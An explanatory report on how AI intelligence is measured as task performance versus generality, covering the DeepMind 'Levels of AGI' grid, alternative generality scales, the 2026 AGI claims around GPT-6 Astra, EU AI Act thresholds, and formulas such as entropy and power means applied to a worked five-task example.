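# Measuring intelligence as task performance and flexibility across domains

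## What performance and flexibility mean

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), performance is how well a system does a given task, and flexibility, which most authors call generality, is how wide a range of tasks it can do competently. Everyday talk of intelligence does not distinguish the two. This causes few problems when describing people, because a person who is very good at one demanding thing can usually learn others. In machines, high performance on one task does not imply flexibility, since a program can outplay every human at chess and be unable to add up a bill.

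A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions. Stockfish, one of the strongest, evaluates millions of positions a second (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). It outputs a move, a line of expected play and a number showing which side stands better. It cannot translate a letter, because it has no way to read one or write an answer. A general AI model can do a far wider range of tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents its model as a leader in computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Such models also play chess, but less well. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) puts two leading ones several hundred rating points below the median grandmaster. *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*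 (Google, 2025) explains that large language models are not built to specialise in a particular game.

The engine is better at chess, and the model is better at nearly everything else. To say which is more intelligent overall, somebody has to decide how much weight to give chess strength relative to skills such as translation, and no fact about either system determines those weights. A tester can still check which system plays better chess and which copes with more kinds of task.

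Skill at chess is good evidence of broader abilities in people, which makes it tempting to treat chess as a test of general intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) points out that no one is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have acquired the skill with abilities that would have served for many other skills. A chess program reaches the same skill differently, because much of the intelligence involved belonged to the researchers who wrote it. Chollet thinks that people who credit the program with that intelligence are confusing a process with its product. His argument rests on a view of intelligence as the acquiring of skills, which a reader who cares only about results may reject. Even so, that reader has to accept that a program's strength at chess is no evidence about what it can do at other tasks. Chollet still considers performance exactly the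 right measure when a fixed task is all that anyone wants done.

### Tasks, domains and kinds of system

A task is a defined problem on which a tester can score success, such as one chess game or one coding job. A domain is a group of related tasks, such as board games or medicine. Domains have no natural boundaries, so whoever does the measuring must decide where one ends and the next begins.

Even within chess, a tester who counts only winning games may rank systems differently from one who also counts explaining moves. Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a small language model joined to a chess network, which plays at about grandmaster level and explains its moves in English. They scored its playing strength, its solving of tactical puzzles and the coherence of its explanations separately. QUEEN plays far better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger general model, but its explanations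 are not quite as coherent. An ordinary chess engine would have no coherence score because it explains nothing.

A narrow system is built or trained for one task or a few closely related ones. A general agent is a single system that works on many different tasks without being rebuilt for each. QUEEN counts as narrow despite its fluent English because its makers trained it for chess. Between these extremes, the label depends on the domain the writer has in mind. Google calls AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, a "general game playing" model. It is general compared with chess engines but narrow compared with a model that also writes software.

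### Three things that go by the name of flexibility

A claim that a system is flexible, or general, could rest on what the system can do today, on the pattern of its successes and failures as problems get harder, or on how fast it learns. These are different properties, and different tests measure them.

Breadth is the number or share of tasks on which a system reaches a stated level of performance. It measures what the system can do now, regardless of how it came to do it. A company could put a chess engine, a translation program and a route planner behind one menu. Each added program would increase the bundle's breadth, even though nothing in it could take on a task its programmers had not foreseen. Many early AI researchers would not have objected to this. Chollet describes a long-dominant view of the mind as a collection of fairly static, special-purpose programs, and he associates it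 above all with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In 1968 Minsky defined AI as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence in humans, and by that definition adding tasks to the list counts as progress.

Difficulty-based generality is how consistently a system solves all tasks up to some difficulty and fails only beyond it. Suppose an office assistant handles every easy request, from sums to short notes to calendar entries, but no hard one, while another system proves some difficult theorems but miscounts the items in a list. The assistant is less impressive but more general in this sense. Its limits are also easier to work around, because a user who knows how hard a task is can predict whether the assistant will manage it. Measuring this kind of generality requires a difficulty scale that makes sense across different kinds of tasks, and such scales are hard to find.

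Learning efficiency is how little experience a system needs to become competent at a task new to it. The idea has a long history in human testing. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, observe that most standard intelligence tests are static: they test knowledge and the ability to solve one-off problems. Someone with a great capacity to learn but very little schooling can do badly on such a test. In a dynamic test, the examiner sets a problem, gives feedback on the attempt and then sets another, so the result depends on how the person adapts. Dynamic tests of people are expensive and leave more room for examiner bias. Legg and Hutter note that when machines are tested, a program can act as the examiner.

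They also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but can do little, while the adult can do a great deal, largely because of experience. Solving a hard problem immediately may only show experience with similar problems, and solving it eventually may only show patience, since blindly trying a vast number of solutions sometimes works. They therefore take intelligence to be the ability to learn as fast as the problem allows.

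The child learns efficiently but has little breadth, while the bundle of programs has breadth but does not learn. A tester who measured only learning efficiency would rank the child higher, and one who measured only breadth would rank the bundle higher, though both could correctly say they had measured generality as they defined it.

### Early attempts at generality

AI researchers aimed at generality long before they had a measure of it. In June 1959, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described their General Problem Solver (GPS) at a conference in Paris, and Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the following month. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems using rules of thumb closely tied to symbolic logic. For GPS, they wanted rules of thumb that would work in any subject.

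Newell, Shaw and Simon described a problem in terms of objects and operators, where an operator is anything that turns one object into another. In chess, the positions are objects and the legal moves are operators. In mathematics, the theorems are objects and the rules of inference are operators. GPS compares the current object with the goal object, finds the most important difference, and searches for an operator that reduces it. If the operator does not fit the current object, making it fit becomes a new, smaller problem, which GPS tries to solve in the same way. They illustrated the procedure with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference to reduce is distance, and a car can do that, but the car won't start and needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

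They called GPS "general" because it separated the problem-solving method from the subject matter. Programmers still had to supply the definitions and rules of each subject by hand. In *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, Newell (1963) wrote of an aspiration for GPS to handle a wide range of tasks. The version he documented had two complete subjects, symbolic logic and the puzzle of missionaries and cannibals, in which two groups must cross a river in a small boat. The common core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic part another 2,100 and the puzzle part 900. GPS was therefore general in design but covered very few subjects. Anyone who judges flexibility by results has to count the subjects a system can handle, however well its method is separated from them.

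John McCarthy, a founder of the field, gave his 1971 Turing Award lecture on generality but was too dissatisfied with his thoughts to publish it. He returned to the topic in a 1987 essay, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, and called the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". He thought GPS had failed as a general problem solver because most problems do not consist in transforming one expression into another, and because most of the knowledge people use to reach their goals does not fit into rules for such transformations. He still credited GPS as the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the particular domain.

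McCarthy listed practical symptoms of missing generality. A small addition to the idea behind a program often forced programmers to rewrite the whole program, starting with the data structures. Nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. One of his examples is MYCIN, a medical program with many rules for inferring which bacterium is making a patient ill. Its formalism could not express that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body. MYCIN could perform its task without this knowledge, which would have carried over to neighbouring tasks. These observations are persuasive as a diagnosis, but they don't provide a scale for measuring how much more general one program is than another.

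Psychologists had a much older statistical idea of generality, the g factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and the g factor summarises these positive correlations across a population. Its strength is a property of the population, so a group with a strong g factor can still contain a few extreme specialists.

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to a single agent of any kind, and they began by collecting existing definitions from psychologists and others. They thought ten of these shared a perspective. Each describes an individual dealing with an environment and succeeding at something, and the emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the individual cannot fully know the environment in advance. They condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range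 of environments." They later turned the sentence into a formula that gives each agent a single score.

Chollet finds two ideas in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. "Achieving goals" refers to skill at tasks, and "a wide range of environments" refers to generality and adaptation. The definition doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other, so an agent that achieves its goals superbly in a few environments and an agent that does so tolerably in many could both arguably satisfy it. It also doesn't specify whether the agent must already have mastered the environments or may learn them after entering them, though Legg and Hutter clearly wanted learning to count.

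### An example with five tasks

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, three agents attempt the same five tasks, and a tester scores each result from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (the best result the task allows).

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Even agent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
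| Uneven agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The specialist resembles the chess engine. Its scores total 1.40, for a mean of 0.28, the lowest of the three, but it does Task 1 better than either of the others. A buyer who needs only Task 1 should ignore the mean and choose the specialist.

The other two agents are harder to separate because they have the same mean score. The even agent's five scores add up to 2.50, and so do the uneven agent's (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.00), so both means are 0.50. The means don't show that the even agent scores 0.50 on every task, while the uneven agent does two tasks very well and fails one completely. The difference is large for a user. The uneven agent scores 0.90 on Task 2, where the even agent scores 0.50, but it scores 0.00 on Task 5.

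The mean does not show evenness here, which is how equally a system spreads its performance over domains, whatever its average level. Each task can be treated as its own domain for this example. The even agent is perfectly even, but so is an agent that scores 0.10 on all five tasks, so evenness alone cannot stand in for quality either.

How the tester groups tasks into domains also affects these numbers, even if the agents themselves don't change. Suppose the tester puts Tasks 1 to 3 in one domain and Tasks 4 and 5 in another, and weights the two equally. The uneven agent then averages about 0.82 in the first domain and 0.025 in the second, so its overall mean drops from 0.50 to 0.42. The even agent's mean stays at 0.50.

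Even the full table leaves out a lot. Comparing scores across tasks assumes that 0.50 on one is worth as much as 0.50 on another. The table also doesn't show how difficult each task is. The uneven agent may have done well on the easiest tasks and poorly on the hardest, as one would expect, or the reverse. And because the scores come from a single sitting, the table doesn't show whether a day of practice at Task 5 would raise the uneven agent's score to 0.90 or leave it at zero.

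## Grids that rate performance and generality separately

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates AI systems by comparing them with people who can do the same task. "Better than half the people who can do this" means much the same for chess as for translation, whereas a score of 0.50 on one task may be worth more or less than 0.50 on another. Most people who use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) mean a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper's grid is meant to have a place for every system, from a calculator upwards, so that people can discuss progress without first agreeing on an end goal.

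Morris and colleagues began by reviewing nine existing definitions of AGI. One came from the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that chatbots such as ChatGPT were already AGI because they could discuss many topics, work in several languages and learn some tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but thought it worth little without reliability. They therefore rate performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does on a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance.

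### Six levels and two columns

The grid's rows are levels of performance, and its columns are "narrow" and "general". The placements of AI systems in the grid date from September 2023, and Morris and colleagues call them approximate.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
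| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet |

Deep Blue is the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo is DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Mechanical Turk is a marketplace where people do small online jobs, so its generality comes from the people doing the work.

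Morris and colleagues count a system as general only if it can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They do not require physical tasks, though these add to a system's generality.

A general system's level is the highest one it meets or exceeds on most tasks. A Competent AGI has to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may do far better on some. In 2023, "Levels of AGI" estimated that leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Emerging AGI overall.

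Uneven systems rate lower under this rule than under an average. In the five-task example of the previous section, the even and uneven agents both had a mean of 0.50. If "most" means four tasks out of five, an agent's rating depends on its fourth-best result, which is 0.50 for the even agent and 0.05 for the uneven one.

On the grid, Stockfish is Superhuman and narrow, while the 2023 version of ChatGPT is Emerging and general. Neither ranks above the other, and nobody has to put chess strength and translation ability on a common scale.

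### Where the models of 2026 belong

In a later revision of the paper, Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 placements. The examples in the general column are therefore several generations old.

Todd still rated the leading models as Emerging in *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from early 2026, when GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were current. He judged them superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert at coding tasks that take several hours. But he thought they were worse than almost all humans at running a project for more than a couple of days, dealing with people who try to cheat them, and learning from long experience. He also wrote that they often failed at simple web navigation.

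Some of this evidence soon became outdated. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on it and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Better computer use removes one of Todd's reasons for the low rating, and the others need to be tested again.

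The researchers who proposed the grid have rated few systems on it since. Their paper on the unevenness of AI abilities, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, January 2026), describes a system's AGI level as a floor of capability above which individual skills rise in spikes. It examines test results for two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but doesn't assign a level to either.

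Shane Legg, a co-author of the grid and co-founder of DeepMind, has also described a shorter scale. It runs from "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, through "full AGI" to superintelligence. He reportedly expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). In June 2026, Legg and his co-authors still discussed the introduction of human-level AGI as a change for society to prepare for (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026).

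### Which tasks, and how many

Morris and colleagues never list the tasks, and they decline to say what share of them counts as "most". They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

The number of tasks that counts as "most" can change a system's rating by two levels. Suppose a system does ten tasks, and its percentiles among skilled adults are 99, 99, 96, 95, 93, 91, 70, 55, 30 and 10. If "most" means six tasks, the rating depends on the sixth-best result, which is 91, so the system is Expert. If it means eight tasks, the relevant result is 55 and the system is Competent. If it means nine, the result is 30 and the system is Emerging. Adding or dropping a few tasks would have a similar effect.

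Morris and colleagues deliberately leave the list of tasks open because they think nobody could write down everything a general intelligence can do. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. A tester can refute a claim that a system has reached a given level by finding enough ordinary human tasks that the system fails. Confirming a claim is harder, because testers must search for failures and find only odd or highly specialised ones, and outsiders can judge that search only if the testers publish what they tried.

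### Which people

A percentile also depends on the comparison group. For every level above Emerging, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. The group is less obvious for chess. The leading language models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested are weaker than the median grandmaster. They would fall short of Competent if compared with grandmasters, but would probably rank high among everyone who knows the rules.

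Todd defends the use of skilled adults by arguing that employers hire specialists, so beating randomly chosen people is of little interest. But this standard is demanding, because the comparison group changes with every task, from translators to programmers to accountants, and no individual belongs to more than a few of these groups. A Competent AGI would therefore have a wider range of skills than any single person. Someone who thinks of human-level intelligence as what one ordinary adult has could reasonably call a system AGI well before it reached Level 2.

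Other researchers have chosen other comparison groups. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. Morris and colleagues (2026) use two groups within a single profile, comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics with an expert average and its visual reasoning with an average for people in general. The model scores far above the expert average in mathematics but well below the general average in visual reasoning. Choosing different groups could shrink or widen part of that gap.

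Comparisons with people also depend on the tools and time those people are allowed. A reader of Todd's essay objected that a human expert is far better at mathematics with a pencil than without one, and better still with mathematical software. Morris and colleagues think the right choice of tools may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

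### Generality in degrees

The grid's most visible limitation is that it has only two values for generality, narrow and general. Stockfish, which plays only chess, shares a cell with AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. A system that could play every board game would still count as narrow, and the grid has no column for a system halfway between that and a chatbot.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind proposed a finer scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and that anyone forecasting an agent's impact needs to know the degree. Their scale has six levels:

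- G.0: the system can perform no task in any domain.
- G.1: the agent masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its ability even to closely related domains.
- G.2: the agent masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: the agent works across several domains that call for different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- G.4: the agent works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
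- G.5: the agent can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "agentic profile" includes generality and three other properties. Autonomy is how far an agent can act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings and how consequential those surroundings are. Goal complexity is how many subgoals it can plan and balance. They rated four systems from 0 to 5 on each property.

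| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scale separates systems that the DeepMind grid groups together. AlphaGo is at G.1, while Waymo's car is at G.2 because driving combines route planning, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules. AlphaZero would presumably also reach G.2, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give board games as the example for that level. A system can also rate lower than another on one property and higher on others. Waymo's car is less general than ChatGPT-3.5, but it acts more independently and on physical streets.

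The upper levels are less informative. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both rated G.3, although Claude could use a browser and call other software. An agent reaches G.4 when it covers a majority of human cognitive domains, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not list the domains or define their boundaries, so "most domains" has the same problem as "most tasks".

The wording of the G scale also includes some performance. An agent at G.1 or G.2 has "mastered" its tasks, so a program that plays only chess, and plays it badly, has no obvious place on the scale. Yet the profile has no separate rating for how well an agent performs. AlphaGo gets a 1 for efficacy because it can affect nothing outside a simulated game, however well it plays. A reader needs the DeepMind levels to see how strong AlphaGo is at Go, and the G scale to see how narrow it is.

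Researchers also disagree about whether generality belongs in a description of agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as one of the properties that make something an agent, but concede that several of the definitions they reviewed don't mention it. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) organise their survey around five dimensions of their own, which include autonomy, learning and adaptation, and coherence over time, but not generality.

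### Ten faculties and a human sample

In March 2026 a group at Google DeepMind that included Morris and Legg published a plan for the tests that the grid lacked. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten faculties drawn from research on human cognition. Eight are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
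- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

A tester gives the system a varied set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The tester then calculates the percentage of people the system beats at each faculty. A system might beat 95% of the sample at reasoning and 20% at learning, and its profile would show both figures without averaging them.

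Reporting a profile across ten faculties addresses several objections to the 2023 grid. The list of faculties is definite, and each is compared against the same group, a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. A profile can also be reported without first deciding what "most" means.

The new comparison group lowers the standard in one respect, since typical adults are easier to beat than specialists, but the standard is still higher than it first appears. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the proportion would be one half to the tenth power, or about one person in a thousand. Human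 abilities are positively correlated, so the real proportion would be higher.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles only with hypothetical systems. They say that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests, and that many of the existing high-quality tests are public and so may have leaked into training data. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the company's announcement of the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a public contest to build the missing tests. A system that cannot plan would probably struggle with long projects, but Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

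Testers must also decide whether to test a model alone or together with its harness, the software it normally runs inside, which determines what it sees, remembers and can use. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, because that is what users get and because developers often do not disclose its parts. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system is allowed to search the internet during a history test, the test measures its skill at searching instead of its memory.

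### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived." Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Business Standard noted that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI.

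AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. Their claims could therefore refer to very different levels on the 2023 grid, where Morris and colleagues placed several definitions of AGI. The definition used by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig corresponds to Emerging, the lowest AI level. The ChatGPT of 2023 already met that definition, so meeting it now would not be new. The definition in OpenAI's charter is three rows higher, at Exceptional. As Business Standard explains, it requires a system to do most kinds of paid work better than people, largely without supervision. Astra would have to do the same to count as AGI under the charter.

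The published results are not enough to answer the second question. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. These results are impressive for a single system, but converting them into a level on the grid would require knowing how skilled adults score on the same tasks.

Without a shared threshold, analysts reached different verdicts about the same model. The consultancy Forrester called Astra an early form of "competent AGI". The label resembles Level 2 of the DeepMind grid but refers to a much less capable system. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes a system that acts effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, works on related tasks over days and recognises gaps in its own knowledge but can't reliably fill them.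 Competence in one domain would not qualify a system for DeepMind's general column. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* contrasts Forrester's verdict with that of the AGI Society, which found the published evidence insufficient to say that Astra had reached AGI.

Some of the evidence also concerned other systems or other set-ups. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society used the case to argue that what several systems can do together is not evidence of what one of them can do. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the test's organisers said even a perfect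 score would not prove AGI.

Brockman could have been more specific. In 2024 OpenAI had told its staff about its own ladder of levels, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company was then at Level 1 and close to Level 2, "Reasoners". The AI commentator Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks, with success on eight as strong evidence of generality. People can check a claim that names its tasks and threshold, even if they disagree with the choice of either.

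The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh explained the vagueness less charitably, telling ACS, the Australian Computer Society's magazine publisher, that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, would drop the term. She argues that it stopped being useful in 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense and clearly below human level in most ways. Such a system is easy to place on a grid that rates generality and performance separately.

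### Generality in law and policy

Legislators have to set a threshold, because companies need to know whether a rule applies to them. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Like the DeepMind grid, this definition combines breadth with a minimum level of performance. The definition is binary, so a provider either has the duties that come with such a model or does not.

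The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 make this easier to check with an indicative criterion. Under it, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess or video-game model that outputs only moves fails the second condition, however much computation its training took. The guidelines also allow exceptions, such as a model built only to transcribe speech, which produces text but is excluded because its range of tasks is narrow.

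The Act then adds a stricter tier for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it presumes a model has once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The first test is meant to assess generality and the second performance, but regulators begin both with the amount of computation used in training. This is convenient because a developer can calculate it before the model is finished. However, it measures neither property directly, and an efficiently trained model could be broad and capable while staying under a threshold.

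In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, adds autonomy as a third property. His other two are generality and intelligence, by which he means roughly what this report calls performance. He considers systems that are strong in all three the most dangerous, because they could replace people instead of assisting them and would be hard to control. A chess engine has extreme performance without generality, and a chatbot that only answers questions has generality without much autonomy. Aguirre wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three while allowing powerful AI that lacks at least one.

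Morris and colleagues also rate autonomy, on a separate scale from "tool" to "agent", but they leave it out of their definition of AGI. In their view, greater capability makes more autonomous uses possible, but people still choose how much autonomy to grant. Aguirre sees autonomy as part of what makes a system dangerous. This difference matters for regulation because rules on how companies use a capable general model may be enough if autonomy is chosen at deployment. The rules must also cover development if developers build autonomy into the model or users can easily add it.

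A system might also do great harm with only one exceptional skill. In their 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues warn that very uneven systems could transform parts of society long before their general floor reaches human level. They also partly support Aguirre's position, because complex catastrophic actions, such as planning a biological attack, usually require a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge rather than a single narrow skill. OpenAI has already had to handle one such skill separately. Astra was the first model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios reported that the company limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers and released the rest of the model widely.

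## Measuring breadth and evenness across domains

A profile of ten percentiles is more informative than a single level, but profiles are hard to rank. Several researchers have proposed formulas that turn a table of scores into one number for flexibility. The formulas give conflicting results even for the three agents in the five-task example, where the specialist scored 1.00 on one task and 0.10 on the other four, the even agent scored 0.50 on all five, and the uneven agent scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.00.

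### Counting tasks above a threshold

The simplest measure of breadth is the number of tasks on which an agent reaches a passing score. If the passing score is 0.4, the specialist passes one task, the uneven agent three and the even agent all five. If it is 0.6, the specialist still passes one and the uneven agent three, but the even agent passes none and drops from first place to last.

The DeepMind grid is a threshold count that requires a system to reach a given performance level on "most tasks". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's G scale, which Lassiter and Bent list as a scale of "task mastery", is also a threshold count.

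A threshold is easy to defend when it comes from a practical need, but otherwise it is arbitrary. If a company has to redo every translation that scores below 0.6, for example, a system that scores 0.59 may be worth no more to it than one that scores zero.

A tester could avoid choosing a threshold by averaging the share of tasks passed across all thresholds between 0 and 1, but the result is the ordinary mean. A task with a score of 0.95 passes at 95% of the thresholds and a task with a score of 0.05 at 5% of them, so each task contributes its score, and the even and uneven agents tie again at 0.50.

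### Goertzel's intellectual breadth

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a measure of generality without a threshold. His paper *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) proposed a "degree of generality" to distinguish general from narrow AI. In a later restatement, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he calls it "intellectual breadth" and describes it as largely independent of how capable the system is. He measures capability separately, as how much an agent can be expected to achieve across all the goals and environments that matter.

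Goertzel begins with contexts, each made up of an environment, a goal and a stretch of time. For each context, he takes the agent's expected achievement per unit of computing resources and multiplies it by a weight for how much the context counts. He then divides each result by the total, so that the agent has a set of shares, q, that add up to 1. Intellectual breadth is the entropy of these shares:

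H = −Σ q ln q

Entropy (H) measures how evenly the total is divided among tasks. It is zero when one task has the whole total and highest when every task has an equal share. Its exponential, e^H, is easier to interpret and can be called the effective number of tasks, because an agent with equal shares in five tasks gets exactly 5.

In the five-task example, suppose all tasks have the same weight and take the same resources to attempt. The uneven agent's scores add up to 2.50, so its shares are 0.38, 0.36, 0.24, 0.02 and 0. Their entropy is about 1.16, which corresponds to 3.2 effective tasks. The specialist has 2.7 effective tasks and the even agent has 5.

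An agent gets 5 whether it scores 0.01 or 1.00 on every task. This is intentional because Goertzel measures capability separately.

Entropy can also fall when an agent improves. If the even agent raised its score on Task 1 from 0.50 to 1.00 and kept its other scores the same, its effective number of tasks would drop from 5 to 4.8. Its scores would be less even, but few people would call it less flexible, since it could still do everything it did before.

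Very low scores can also greatly increase the number of effective tasks. The specialist gets 2.7 effective tasks while doing only one task well, because the measure treats its four scores of 0.10 as real ability spread across tasks. If those four scores were 0.01, the result would be 1.2. This matters for multiple-choice tests, where a system with no ability can score about 25% by guessing among four options. A tester would have to subtract the score expected from guessing before calculating entropy.

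Goertzel's adjustment for resources addresses another kind of false breadth by counting success through exhaustive search for less than success that takes little computing power. If the even agent needed ten times as much computing power for Task 5 as for each of the other tasks, its breadth would fall from 5 to 4.3.

The weights are harder to justify. Goertzel and Monroe argue in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that any real intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles with structures suited to the tasks and environments in which it arose. On that view, it makes sense to measure breadth relative to a particular world, but someone still has to decide which contexts belong to that world and how much each one counts.

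### Averages that give more weight to low scores

Another approach keeps the level of performance in the result but makes weak tasks count for more. A power mean raises each of n scores to a power p, takes the average, and then reverses the first step by raising the average to the power 1/p:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. Lower values of p give low scores more influence. The formula is undefined when p is 0, but as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, and as p decreases toward negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

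| Agent | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Even agent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uneven agent | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Uneven agent with 0.01 on Task 5 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

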